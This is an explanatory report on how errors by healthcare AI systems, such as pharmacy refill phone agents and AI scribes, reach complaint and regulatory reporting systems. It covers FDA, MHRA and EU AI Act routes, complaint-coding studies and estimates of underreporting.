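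Some failures would not show up even in complete reports. If a phone agent understands 98% of callers with a local accent and 85% of callers with a foreign one, each failed call looks like an ordinary misunderstanding, and the problem appears only when someone compares the groups. Babic and colleagues make the same point about devices that estimate the probability of disease. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and he does not have it, nobody can tell from that one case whether the device malfunctioned. They also imagine a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. The doctors would be unlikely to report it, because nothing has broken.

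*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices and found 489 adverse events linked to 36 of them: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The review *From model failure to system harm* describes an analysis of 266 reports, of which 16% involved harm and 4% were near misses. Errors that someone catches in time are usually more common than errors that hurt a patient, so the low share of near misses probably reflects the reporting rules and people's habits.

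*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large study of recalls, examined 903 devices. A software recall can mean an update that corrects a fault. Devices with information missing from their clinical studies were more likely to be recalled, and the most frequent trigger was a problem with how people used the device. The second finding is more relevant to phone agents, which depend on what callers say and how they say it. However, most of the devices read scans or analyse measurements for professionals such as radiologists, who can look at a scan again. A patient who mishears the name of a drug may have nothing to check it against.

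Even finding the reports takes a lot of work. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search of several regulators' databases, each of which required an adapted method. The naming systems for devices had no codes for AI, so the researchers screened reports by hand. They also tried automated language analysis, but it was not accurate enough. In a letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association complained that the reporting tool had no fields for risks specific to AI. It suggested adding fields for unstable results and for differences between the data that trained a system and the patients who use it.

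### Pharmacy boards and medication errors

Pharmacies have their own reporting systems, which apply whether or not the software is a medical device. Each American state has a pharmacy board that licenses pharmacies and pharmacists, and a patient who receives the wrong tablets can complain to it. The board can investigate the pharmacy, but it does not normally license the company that supplied the phone agent. Patients are not required to complain, and they have no standard way to report that an AI was involved, so the board will know about the AI only if they mention it.

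California also makes it easier for staff to complain. Chain pharmacies there must display a notice explaining how employees can file a complaint, according to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *The Script* (2026). The board accepts anonymous complaints, though it warns that they can be difficult to investigate. It also has a separate email address for reporting conditions that pose an immediate risk. Employees are well placed to notice problems with a phone agent because a technician may reshelve several wrong refills in a week, while each customer usually knows only about their own.

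California requires community pharmacies to report medication errors to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an outside nonprofit, within 14 days of discovering them. The latest report covers 2,357 cases from June to December 2025. In 24.4% of them, or about 575, a patient received someone else's medicine, most often because an employee handed over the wrong bag. When many pharmacies report the same ordinary mistake, the board can recommend a simple remedy. Here it recommends checking the customer's full name and date of birth at the till.

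The system would be less useful for finding faults in a phone agent. California law defines a medication error as a departure from the prescription that the prescriber has not authorised, excluding anything the pharmacy corrects before the patient gets the drug. Suppose the invented chain operates in California and, of its 12 complaints after the update, 5 concern missed refills, 4 concern wrong strengths that staff caught at the counter, and 3 concern wrong strengths that patients took home. It would have to report only the last 3. Nor would it have to report an unwanted refill that matches a valid prescription, like those some Kinney customers described. The board's summary sorts errors by what happened to the patient and does not mention AI, so even the 3 reported cases would probably look like ordinary dispensing errors.

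This definition is defensible for a system that aims to improve dispensing. A pharmacy chain that wants to know whether its phone agent is getting worse needs a broader one that includes near misses and unwanted refills. It also needs to record which version of the software handled each call.

### Reporting in Britain and the European Union

In England, NHS staff can record safety incidents, including near misses, in a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. NHS contracts require hospitals to use it. General practices have faced weaker expectations and have historically supplied a very small part of the national total. A receptionist could describe a garbled message from Emma in the free text, and the incident would qualify even though Emma is probably not a medical device. A patient who cannot get through on the phone is more likely to tell the practice or a local Healthwatch,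 as happened in South Yorkshire.

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, runs the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 in response to thalidomide. Anyone can use it to report a suspected side effect of a medicine or a problem with a medical device, including software and AI that count as devices. Reporting is voluntary for patients and professionals, but since June 2025 device manufacturers in Great Britain have had to report serious incidents within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and serious threats to public health. The scheme helps with a symptom checker that the MHRA regulates, but does little for a patient whose AI receptionist wrote down the wrong medicine. Someone filing a Yellow Card about that medicine would describe the symptoms and might never mention the phone call.

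Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to someone's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death. A clinic that uses the system and identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, so the Act does more than American device law to get incidents in doctors' offices reported.

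High-risk systems include those that triage patients in emergency care and many that are medical devices. An AI refill line or receptionist that only takes messages would probably fall outside Article 73, for much the same reason it falls outside the FDA's rules. For AI that is itself a medical device, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's device rules already require manufacturers to report harm to health.

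The Act, as passed in 2024, set the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026 for uses such as emergency triage, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. A clinic would need to check the amended text to know whether its supplier already has to report.

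| Route | Who must report | Deadline | Can a report show that AI was involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device report | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and some other facilities | Manufacturers: 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if urgent; facilities: 10 work days | Through the product name or description; no fields for AI-specific risks |
| Complaint to a US state pharmacy board | Nobody | None for patients | Only if the person complaining mentions it |
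| California medication error report | Community pharmacies | 14 days after discovery | The board's published summary does not mention AI |
| Learn from Patient Safety Events, England | NHS hospitals; weaker expectation for general practices | No single legal deadline | In the free text |
| MHRA, including Yellow Card | Device manufacturers; voluntary for everyone else | 15 days for most serious incidents | Yes, if the AI is a medical device |
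| Article 73, EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI | 15 days; 10 for a death | Yes, since every report concerns an AI system |

### What the FDA asked in 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited answers to its questions until 19 October. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions. The paper is a long way from a rule. The FDA says on the paper's web page that it is not proposing any change of policy or addressing whether it has the legal power to carry out the paper's ideas. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance followed years later.

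The paper ranks a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A score for future heart disease ranks low for independence, strong advice to go to an emergency department ranks higher, and prescribing a drug without supervision ranks highest. If the FDA treated Utah's prescription-renewal chatbot as a device, it would rank near the top for independence, although the harm from a wrong renewal would depend on the drug.

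The FDA's question most relevant to complaints is whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product before release if the manufacturer monitored it more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring lists three forms of monitoring that the agency has in mind: repeating tests against thresholds set in advance, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance as patients or the underlying model change.

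All three look for harm instead of waiting for someone to report it. A clinician who reads transcripts can find a wrong dose that the patient never noticed. But samples miss rare errors. Suppose a reviewer reads a random sample of 500 of the invented chain's 50,000 monthly calls, and a dangerous error occurs in one call in 1,000. The error would occur in about 50 calls that month, but there would be a 61% chance that the sample included none of them. Complaints can come from any of the 50,000 calls, which is a good reason to keep both complaints and sampling.

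The paper also raises the question of how a manufacturer should detect changes in a model that another company supplies. The current rules leave a gap here. Lenz explains that they require manufacturers to recheck a released product when its design changes, but a generative product can drift without anyone deliberately changing it. She thinks the proposals for monitoring after release may need new legal powers. She also doubts that the FDA will make the trade, because it has suggested it for other devices and then held back in practice.

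The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups argued developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their tools. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency to decide whether each function is a device before assessing its risk. The Chamber also opposes treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. The Chamber would be right about a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment, but a patient alone on the phone with a refill agent has no professional to catch a mistake.

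An earlier FDA request for comment on how AI devices perform in real use had drawn more than 100 responses and shown the same disagreement. According to Healthcare Dive, the device industry group AdvaMed said that existing quality rules were robust and that duplicating them could harm both safety and innovation. Hospitals wanted monitoring but said manufacturers should do it, since small and rural hospitals might lack the staff. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to concentrate on tools that diagnose or treat disease rather than administrative ones. If the FDA followed that advice, AI refill lines and receptionists would stay outside its monitoring even as that monitoring improved.

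Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that people experience a malfunctioning device as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed. She wrote that these burdens rarely appear in traditional reporting metrics. Patients complain of much the same problems when a phone agent fails.

The hospitals have a point about who should monitor, because a supplier can compare hundreds of customers and see that an error began everywhere on the same day, which no single clinic can do. But patients mostly complain to the clinic or pharmacy, so a supplier that relies on its own complaints file will miss much of what they say. In a workable system, clinics and pharmacies would need to pass complaints to the supplier, and the supplier would need to tell all its customers what it found. In November 2024, according to RAPS, members of an FDA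 advisory committee suggested most of the parts of such a system: regular in-house checks of what the chatbot had told people, a way to report errors to the manufacturer, and one shared database for error reports. The FDA has not built such a database for conversational AI.

### Databases built from the news

Several public databases accept incidents involving any kind of AI. The best known, the AI Incident Database, began in 2020. Its volunteers and editors add events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did, usually based on news stories. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news automatically. Both can include a refill agent that MAUDE would leave out, because neither requires the software to be a medical device.

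The AI Incident Database also groups stories about the same event under one entry. This avoids one of the problems with press coverage of Emma, where several outlets reported a single patient's experience. However, it makes harm harder to count, because a pharmacy chain's faulty phone agent would probably be one incident whether it had affected a dozen customers or ten thousand. The number of entries may also rise only because journalists have become more interested in AI.

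The greatest loss comes earlier, because most bad calls never become news. A patient who goes a week without her tablets after a missed refill has good reason to complain to the pharmacy, but a reporter is unlikely to write about her unless others tell the same story. News-based collections are better used as a source of test cases. Before switching on a phone agent, a pharmacy could read the entries about similar systems and test its own agent for each reported failure, including those that happened only once.

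## What studies of user feedback have found

A pharmacy chain has to turn complaints into comparable records before it can count them. Complaints may arrive as web forms, spoken remarks that a technician records in a couple of words, or long voicemails that cover several problems, such as the phone agent, parking and a missing inhaler. Researchers have tested ways of coding this kind of text on letters to hospitals, complaints to clinics and doctors' comments about AI note-taking software. None of the studies below covered patients' complaints about a refill line or an AI receptionist, so their results apply only partly to those systems.

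### From a message to a record

The coder's first job is to remove duplicates. A customer who gets the wrong strength of a drug may email head office, tell the pharmacist and post an online review, and a chain that counts messages would count her complaint three times. Matching the phone number, prescription and date will catch many repeats. The chain should still keep all three texts, because the pharmacist's note may include a drug name missing from the email.

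The coder then separates safety complaints from service complaints by asking whether the failure could leave someone with the wrong medicine, without the right one, or waiting too long for care. Many complaints concern both. The customer's tone is a poor guide, because people can be furious about a service problem such as the hold music and cheerful about a safety problem such as "another bottle I didn't order."

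The coder next records the type of problem, its severity and any harm that followed. Finally, the coder finds the call and attaches its transcript and the software version that handled it. The coder has to do this quickly if the chain deletes recordings after a few weeks.

### The Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool

Gillespie and Reader, two psychologists at the London School of Economics, developed a scheme for coding complaints by type and severity, and tested whether different people would apply it in the same way (*The Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool*). They had earlier reviewed 59 studies of healthcare complaints and found that 40% of the coding schemes had no category for safety. They reduced the 729 codes from those studies to seven categories, which they refined on about 1,080 letters to NHS hospital trusts. The last column of the table gives invented complaints about a phone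 agent.

| Domain | Category | What it covers | Possible complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Quality | Standards of clinical care | "Nobody checked whether I still need these" |
| Clinical | Safety | Errors, incidents and staff competence | "It ordered 10 mg and I take 5" |
| Management | Environment | Facilities, equipment and staffing | "The phone system was down all morning" |
| Management | Institutional processes | Bureaucracy, waiting and access | "I can't get past the machine" |
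| Relationship | Listening | Staff disregard what patients tell them | "I said no and it sent them anyway" |
| Relationship | Communication | Staff give patients wrong information or none | "It never told me the refill was ready" |
| Relationship | Respect and patient rights | Disrespect or violations of rights | "It told my neighbour what I take" |

Coders using Gillespie and Reader's (2015) manual, *Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool*, can place a complaint in several categories. For each category, they rate severity from 0 (not present) to 3 (high) by comparing the complaint with examples. A slight delay in giving medication is low severity, forgetting to give it is medium, and giving the wrong medication is high. Coders rate harm separately, from 0 (no information) to 5 (death, or multiple or permanent injuries). A wrong drug that someone catches in time can therefore score 3 for severity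 even though it caused no harm, which is how a pharmacy would want to record a near miss.

Coders following the manual take complaints at face value and code the words on the page without drawing inferences. Some people object that complaints are unreliable because many turn out to be unfounded, but *Identifying hot spots for harm and blind spots across the care pathway*, a study of complaints about general practice, argues that the outcome of the investigation doesn't matter because the patient saw a need to complain. That is reasonable for a researcher looking for places where patients run into trouble. A pharmacy chain also needs to know whether the phone agent or the doctor got the dose wrong, and it may have a recording that shows which. It should store the customer's account and the result of the investigation in separate fields.

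To test the tool, Gillespie and Reader gave 14 people with master's-level training in psychology a five-hour course and had them code 125 letters. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Safety scored lowest, at 0.69, and respect scored highest, at 0.91. On a more conservative statistic, Fleiss' kappa, safety tied for the highest score, at 0.61. The two statistics differ most for categories that rarely occur, because coders easily agree that a rare problem is absent. These scores don't show that safety is unusually hard to code, but coders will disagree about some of the cases that matter most. Agreement on harm, by another measure, was 0.68.

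The letters averaged about 2,700 characters, so a pharmacy that receives ten-word complaints cannot assume its staff will agree on how to code them as well as the coders of the letters did. It could have two people independently code the same 50 complaints and compare the results. The letters contained an average of 1.94 problems each, so a form that allows only one label per complaint would have missed nearly half of the problems.

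### Whether complaints track hospital safety

Gillespie and Reader suggested that the tool could help compare hospitals. In a published response, *Healthcare Complaints* (2017), a reader objected that such comparisons assume the volume and strength of complaints accurately reflect the standard of care.

Reader and Gillespie (2020), in *Stakeholders in safety*, compared 2,017 complaints from 59 hospital trusts with each trust's mortality ratio, which is the number of patients who died divided by the number expected to die given how ill they were. The number of complaints per 1,000 admissions showed no relationship with mortality, and neither did the complaints' tone, which the researchers measured by scoring positive and negative words. But trusts whose complaints described more severe clinical problems tended to have higher mortality, with a correlation of 0.27 (p = 0.04).

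This relationship is weak, and severity was one of four patient-based measures the researchers tested, so the result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. However, severity remained a significant predictor (p < 0.01) in a second analysis that also included staff surveys and incident reports. Staff filed almost 243,000 incident reports, but their number was unrelated to mortality. The researchers asked 137 trusts for complaints, and those that supplied usable ones may have differed from the rest.

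The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to rank pharmacies by number of complaints. It matters less for the invented chain, which compares itself with its own past, because hospitals differ in how easy they make it to complain, while a single chain's procedures may stay the same for months. The chain still has good reason to record the severity of complaints as well as the total. Deaths are also too remote from most refill errors to be a useful measure, and a count of wrong orders found by listening to calls would be better.

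Patients may also report problems that staff have missed. In *Online patient feedback as a safety valve*, Gillespie and Reader (2022) built an automated measure of safety incidents in online comments about care in England. The measure was associated with hospital mortality and independent of the incidents that staff reported. Patients often said that nobody had noticed or resolved the incident.

### Coding one complaint

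Suppose a customer of the invented chain writes about its male-voiced phone agent, "He calls all the time and doesn't say what the drug is." One of the Kinney customers Alfred interviewed had much the same problem.

The coder finds a technician's note, "upset re robot calls", from two days earlier with the same phone number. She merges the two records, keeps both texts, and counts them as one complaint, although "all the time" suggests several calls.

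The coder marks the complaint as a safety matter because the second half of the sentence means that the agent is asking someone to approve a medicine she cannot identify. A hurried manager might stop reading after the first half, which describes a nuisance.

She then applies the Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool, treating the agent as a member of staff. The missing name belongs under communication. It seems close enough to the manual's example of medium severity, a failure to tell a patient about the care plan, to score 2. The frequent calls might belong under institutional processes, but the examples there involve patients who cannot get through or whose calls nobody returns, so another coder could reasonably leave that category at 0. Safety gets 0 because the customer reports no error and the rules forbid inferring one. Harm gets 0 for lack of information.

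A strict coder would therefore file a medication hazard as a relationship problem with no reported harm. The tool works well enough for its purpose, which is to find broad trends in hospital complaints. The chain needs an extra field to record whether the same failure could lead a patient to take the wrong medicine or miss the right one, as it could here.

The call log then shows that the updated software called the customer six times in nine days. In the recordings, the agent mentions "your prescription ending in 4417" and asks for a yes or no. The customer said yes twice. The previous version named the drug, but the supplier removed the name so that the agent wouldn't reveal it to whoever answered the phone, which fixed a privacy problem but created a safety problem. The supplier could solve both by having the agent confirm the customer's date of birth before naming the drug.

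The coder keeps the original codes and adds what the investigation found: two refills that the customer did not need and no injury. The chain can also search its transcripts for every refill that a customer approved without hearing the drug's name. That search would give it a count and a denominator, which the complaint can't provide.

### What doctors wrote about an AI scribe

The closest large study of feedback on a healthcare AI system in daily use examined an AI scribe, which listens to appointments and writes the doctor's notes. The scribe does not converse with patients, and a doctor can correct its mistakes before anyone acts on them. The complaints also come from doctors, who can recognise a wrong dose more easily than most customers who call a pharmacy refill line.

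In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 50,123 outpatient appointments at a large American hospital system between June 2024 and October 2025. The 470 doctors had chosen to use a scribe made by Abridge and could comment on each note inside the app. They left written feedback on 467 appointments (0.93%). Only 55 of the doctors wrote any, and one of them wrote 151 comments.

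The researchers used a language model to convert each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings got similar numbers. A second program then grouped similar comments into clusters. The researchers read the clusters and removed those that were mostly praise, fragments such as "Hi", or otherwise irrelevant to safety. This removed 77 comments, and they clustered the remaining 390 again. The second round mattered because the first had left 148 comments unclustered, many of them clearly about safety.

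The largest of the eight final clusters, with 72 comments (18.5%), concerned medication errors, such as misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for gradually changing a dose. Two clusters, together 15.4% of comments, concerned the patient's history and the doctor's assessment and plan. Some of these comments described existing conditions that the scribe had recorded wrongly or conditions it had invented, while others described disorganised notes or missing details. Another 9.5% described misattribution, such as the scribe confusing a patient's history with a caregiver's.

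The researchers filtered the comments by removing whole clusters instead of judging each comment, so the 390 "safety-related" comments still included complaints about formatting and wording. A comment about a dangerous dose could also have been removed with a cluster of praise.

A few prolific doctors shaped the results even more. Sleep medicine accounted for 17.2% of the comments, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so many. To limit this effect, Dai and colleagues kept at most ten comments per doctor. The cap affected five doctors and left 101 of the 390 comments, which implies that those five had written about 339, or 87%. The sleep cluster remained after the cap. The researchers had kept each prolific doctor's ten most typical comments, so a sleep specialist's ten would still mostly be about sleep. This method would also tend to discard a doctor's one unusual comment, which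 might be the most important.

The medication cluster made up 21 of the 101 remaining comments, about the same share as before, so the finding does not depend entirely on the heaviest users. A pharmacy could make the same check by counting both complaints and the people who made them. Twelve complaints from twelve customers are more worrying than twelve from one person, unless that person is a pharmacist reporting problems seen across all customers' refills.

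The 0.93% is a rate of commenting and cannot be used as an error rate. Measuring the error rate requires auditing the notes directly. Dai and colleagues point out that doctors may correct an error without reporting it. They treat the comments as signs that safety problems exist and make no claim about how common they are. Some of the same researchers have also proposed pooling individual reports to evaluate AI systems after release.

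A separate survey collected 428 responses from 279 doctors, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Some reported that the scribe had invented diagnoses and examination findings. Others said it reduced mistakes because they no longer had to type and listen at the same time. An operator that collects only complaints would miss that benefit and might roll back a system that was safer overall than its fallback.

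### Tracing feedback to a fix

Dai and colleagues could show what doctors complained about, but not how anyone responded. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tried to trace complaints to their outcomes. Their system, Hyperscribe, also listens to appointments, but it converts the conversation into specific changes to the patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a medication order. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe.

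Clinicians submitted 107 comments between September and December 2025, and the team linked each to an internal investigation record with six possible outcomes: an improvement, a request for more information, an explanation to the customer, a planned feature, a longer investigation, or a change to one organisation's settings. The published table lists only 19 outcomes: six improvements, seven explanations to customers, four changes to an organisation's settings and two planned features. At least 81 comments were not praise, so most of the criticism has no published outcome.

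The 107 comments led to six fixes, but one fix can address many complaints. Eight comments concerned misattribution. In one, a clinician wrote that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The software turns audio into a transcript, the transcript into instructions, and the instructions into changes to the record. It saves its work at each stage, so the team could trace the fault to vague guidance about identifying speakers in the second stage. The team rewrote the guidance and switched to a speech-recognition service that distinguished speakers better. Comments about misattribution fell to two, but because the team made both changes, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

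A refill agent could keep similar records of the audio, the transcript, the prescription it matched and the order it placed. If a customer asked for one drug and got another, the pharmacy could then see whether the agent misheard the name or heard it correctly but picked the wrong prescription. The supplier would need to fix a different part of the software in each case.

Shah and colleagues also report that the share of comments describing errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December, while the share containing praise rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. They see this as evidence that their fixes worked. The monthly numbers must be small, since the percentages would fit counts as low as 11 errors in 14 comments in September and 6 in 20 in December. The share of errors could also have fallen because frustrated clinicians stopped commenting. In the team's separate tests on 823 cases, the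 largest improvement came with newer underlying models, so some of the change may not have been due to feedback. A count of errors per thousand appointments would have been more convincing.

The most alarming problem in the paper is "cross-patient data contamination" with an unclear cause, which Shah and colleagues give as an example of a problem that needs a longer investigation. It appears only in the definitions, and the results table lists no outcomes of that type. An operator that receives such a complaint should address it before requests for a better pause button, which is a good reason to code severity before assigning work to engineers.

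### Letting a language model sort complaints

A language model can read thousands of complaints in minutes, but it is less certain whether it can identify the dangerous ones. Koh, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*, tested three models on 1,816 complaints to seven public clinics in Singapore. Two people had coded each complaint with the general-practice version of the Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool, and a third helped when they disagreed.

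GPT-3.5 turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same domain (clinical, management or relationship) as the people in 78% to 81% of cases. They chose the same severity in only 49% to 54%, even though the researchers had given them the correct category first. All three models are now far behind the best available.

The overall figures conceal a more serious weakness. People had coded 318 complaints as clinical, the domain that includes safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at deciding whether a complaint belonged there, at 88.3%. But a program that never labelled anything clinical would have scored 82.5%, because most complaints were about something else. Koh and colleagues also give an F1 score, which combines how many clinical complaints a model found with how often its clinical labels were right:

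F1 = 2 × (clinical complaints found) / [2 × (clinical complaints found) + (total errors)]

Claude's accuracy of 88.3% (about 212 errors) and F1 score of 0.53 imply that it found about 120 of the 318 clinical complaints, or 38%. By the same calculation, GPT-4o mini found about 166, or 52%, although its accuracy was lower. It found more because it applied the clinical label more freely, but it also produced roughly 87 false labels, compared with Claude's 14. An operator that chose the more accurate model would have missed more of the clinical complaints, which it most needed to see.

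The missed complaints were classified under management or relationships, and a pharmacy would probably send complaints in those categories to customer service. A customer who reports a wrong dose may then get an apology and a voucher while the agent keeps making the same mistake. If a sorter found only half of the invented chain's safety complaints, the rise from 4 to 12 would look like a rise from 2 to 6, which is easier to dismiss as chance. The sorter may also miss some kinds of safety complaints more often than others, for instance if it classifies every remark about accents as a service matter.

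Part of the problem was that each complaint could have only one label. Koh and colleagues found that the models did better when they could choose several, but kept to one label because they wanted to identify the main issue. For safety monitoring, several labels are better, because a complaint that is mostly about rudeness but mentions the wrong tablets needs to reach a pharmacist.

Newer models do much better on a related task. In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to decide whether hospital events were reportable under Minnesota's rules. The 5,074 cases were synthetic incident reports, some missing a crucial fact that the model could ask for. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were right about 95% of the time overall, but only 65% and 67% of the time when the rules were ambiguous and the right answer was "uncertain". GPT-5 scored 90% overall but only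 8% on those ambiguous cases, where it usually called the event reportable.

That is a safer mistake than the ones in Singapore, since a false alert takes only a few minutes of someone's time. But the results may overstate how well the models would sort complaints, because the cases were tidy clinical narratives, while a customer may write only "wrong again!!". With such a message, it matters most whether the model asks questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 asked none in 9% and 16% of the cases with missing facts, respectively. A model that cannot contact the customer or look up the call would have to guess.

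A chain that gets 300 complaints of all kinds a month may not need a model to sort them. At two minutes each, a person could read them all in ten hours. A larger operator could have the model flag anything that mentions a drug, a dose, a refill or a symptom, and have a pharmacist read those complaints along with a random sample of the rest. The sample would help check the model's sorting, but it could miss every misfiled safety complaint. If 6 safety complaints were among 294 that the model had filed as service, a random sample of 50 would have about a one-in-three chance of including none of them.

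The operator should record which version of the sorter it used, since a new version can change the count of safety complaints. Running the previous months' complaints through the new sorter would make the counts comparable.

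## How much harm goes unreported

Each of the invented chain's 12 complaints passed through all five steps between a harm and a usable report. To estimate the total number of errors from these complaints, the chain needs the reporting share, the fraction of harmful events that lead to a report. No one seems to have published a measurement of it for a refill line or an AI receptionist. But drug-safety researchers have measured it many times for medicines, and several teams have looked for AI errors without waiting for complaints.

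### What drug safety has measured

Measuring what share of events gets reported requires a second count of the same events that doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. In England, researchers have used dispensing records to identify everyone who received a newly marketed drug. They then sent each prescriber a form asking what had happened to the patient, which events the prescriber suspected the drug had caused, and which of those the prescriber had reported. The share is the number of reported reactions divided by the number of suspected ones.

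Researchers can also compare rates. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares the number of reactions people reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number an active study found per 10,000 daily doses used. If the first figure were 2 and the second 40, the share of reactions reported would be 5%. The researchers work for a drug company, Laboratorios Sophia. Their method has a small flaw because people don't use everything they buy, so dividing by doses sold makes reporting look worse than it is.

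The most familiar figure comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), in which Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions that researchers found had never reached the reporting system. The unreported share ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the results, so each report represents between five and six reactions at the low end of that range and 50 at the high end.

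Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, though not in every setting. In five studies of general practice, a median of 80% of the more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. In another 19 studies, each of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

Reporting rates in individual examples differ even more. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a drug reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away, is hard for a hospital to overlook. Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that only 4% of 674 Canadian cases over six years reached the national reporting programme. The same review describes an Australian centre where staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

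Later reviews examined why people don't report adverse drug reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had strongly linked underreporting to professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023) examined the same question for patients in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*. A 2026 review, *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, still found underreporting across settings. If knowledge and attitudes matter this much, an operator can change the share of harm reported to it by training staff or telling patients what to look for.

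The chain therefore shouldn't assume that the 6% applies to its own customers. Hazell and Shakir compared the reactions with reports to local, regional or national systems, and said that direct reporting by patients still needed study. The chain's share could be higher, because telling the person at the counter is easier than filling in an official form. But it could also be lower, because a doctor who suspects a drug reaction has medical training and the patient's chart, while a customer may not even know that an AI took her order.

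The events also differ, because an adverse drug reaction has by definition physically affected someone, while a wrong refill may never be taken. A pharmacy that counts every wrong or missed refill, as the calculations below do, should expect a smaller fraction of them to lead to complaints than if it counted only those that hurt someone.

### An audit of three AI scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial AI scribes the same 142 consultations, mostly in August 2026, and checked the resulting 565 notes. The consultations, none of which involved a real patient, were 57 recordings of British doctors with actors, 45 simulated American appointments and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote, 30 of them with deliberate traps.

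An AI model went through every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the transcript, with instructions to reject the error if they could find any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements. Only 618 errors remained, but they affected 177 notes, or 31.3%.

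Some of the errors would worry a pharmacist. A doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. Another note replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

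Fox and colleagues then varied the standard of review on a fixed set of 115 of the notes. The original panel found at least one failure in 27.8% of them. The more lenient of the two models, applying the same strict instruction alone, did so in 54.8%. The stricter model did so in 96.5% when it instead followed a relaxed instruction to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

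The human checks suggest that the strict panel rejected many real errors, though there is no outside standard for deciding which figure is right. A doctor on the research team and an independent clinician, neither of whom knew the panel's verdicts, upheld 32 of 33 errors that the panel had accepted and all 13 of the rejected ones they saw. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error.

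The traps don't explain the high failure rate, since notes from those scenarios failed less often (18.3%) than notes from the British recordings (43.4%). A more serious objection is that the scribes had no patient records, so their notes sometimes contained an invented name, sex or date where a clinic's system might have supplied the real one. Without those errors, the overall failure rate falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. The audit also didn't compare the scribes' notes with notes written by doctors. The researchers have no scribe to promote, but they work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they benefit if buyers conclude that scribes need more evaluation.

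### How many scribe errors drew a comment

The doctors whose feedback Dai and colleagues studied commented on 0.93% of their appointments. If 27.8% of the notes from those appointments contained a failure, as in the audit's strict review, and every comment was about a different failing note, the doctors would have commented on about 3% of the failing notes (0.93 ÷ 27.8). The true share would be lower because some comments were praise. Under the relaxed standard, it would be at most about 1%.

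This is only a rough guide. Fox and colleagues didn't name the scribes they tested, so readers can't tell whether they included the one Dai and colleagues studied, and mock consultations may be easier or harder to record than real ones. The 0.93% also depends heavily on one doctor, who wrote nearly a third of the comments. If that doctor had not commented, the figure would have been about a third lower, even with no change in the scribe.

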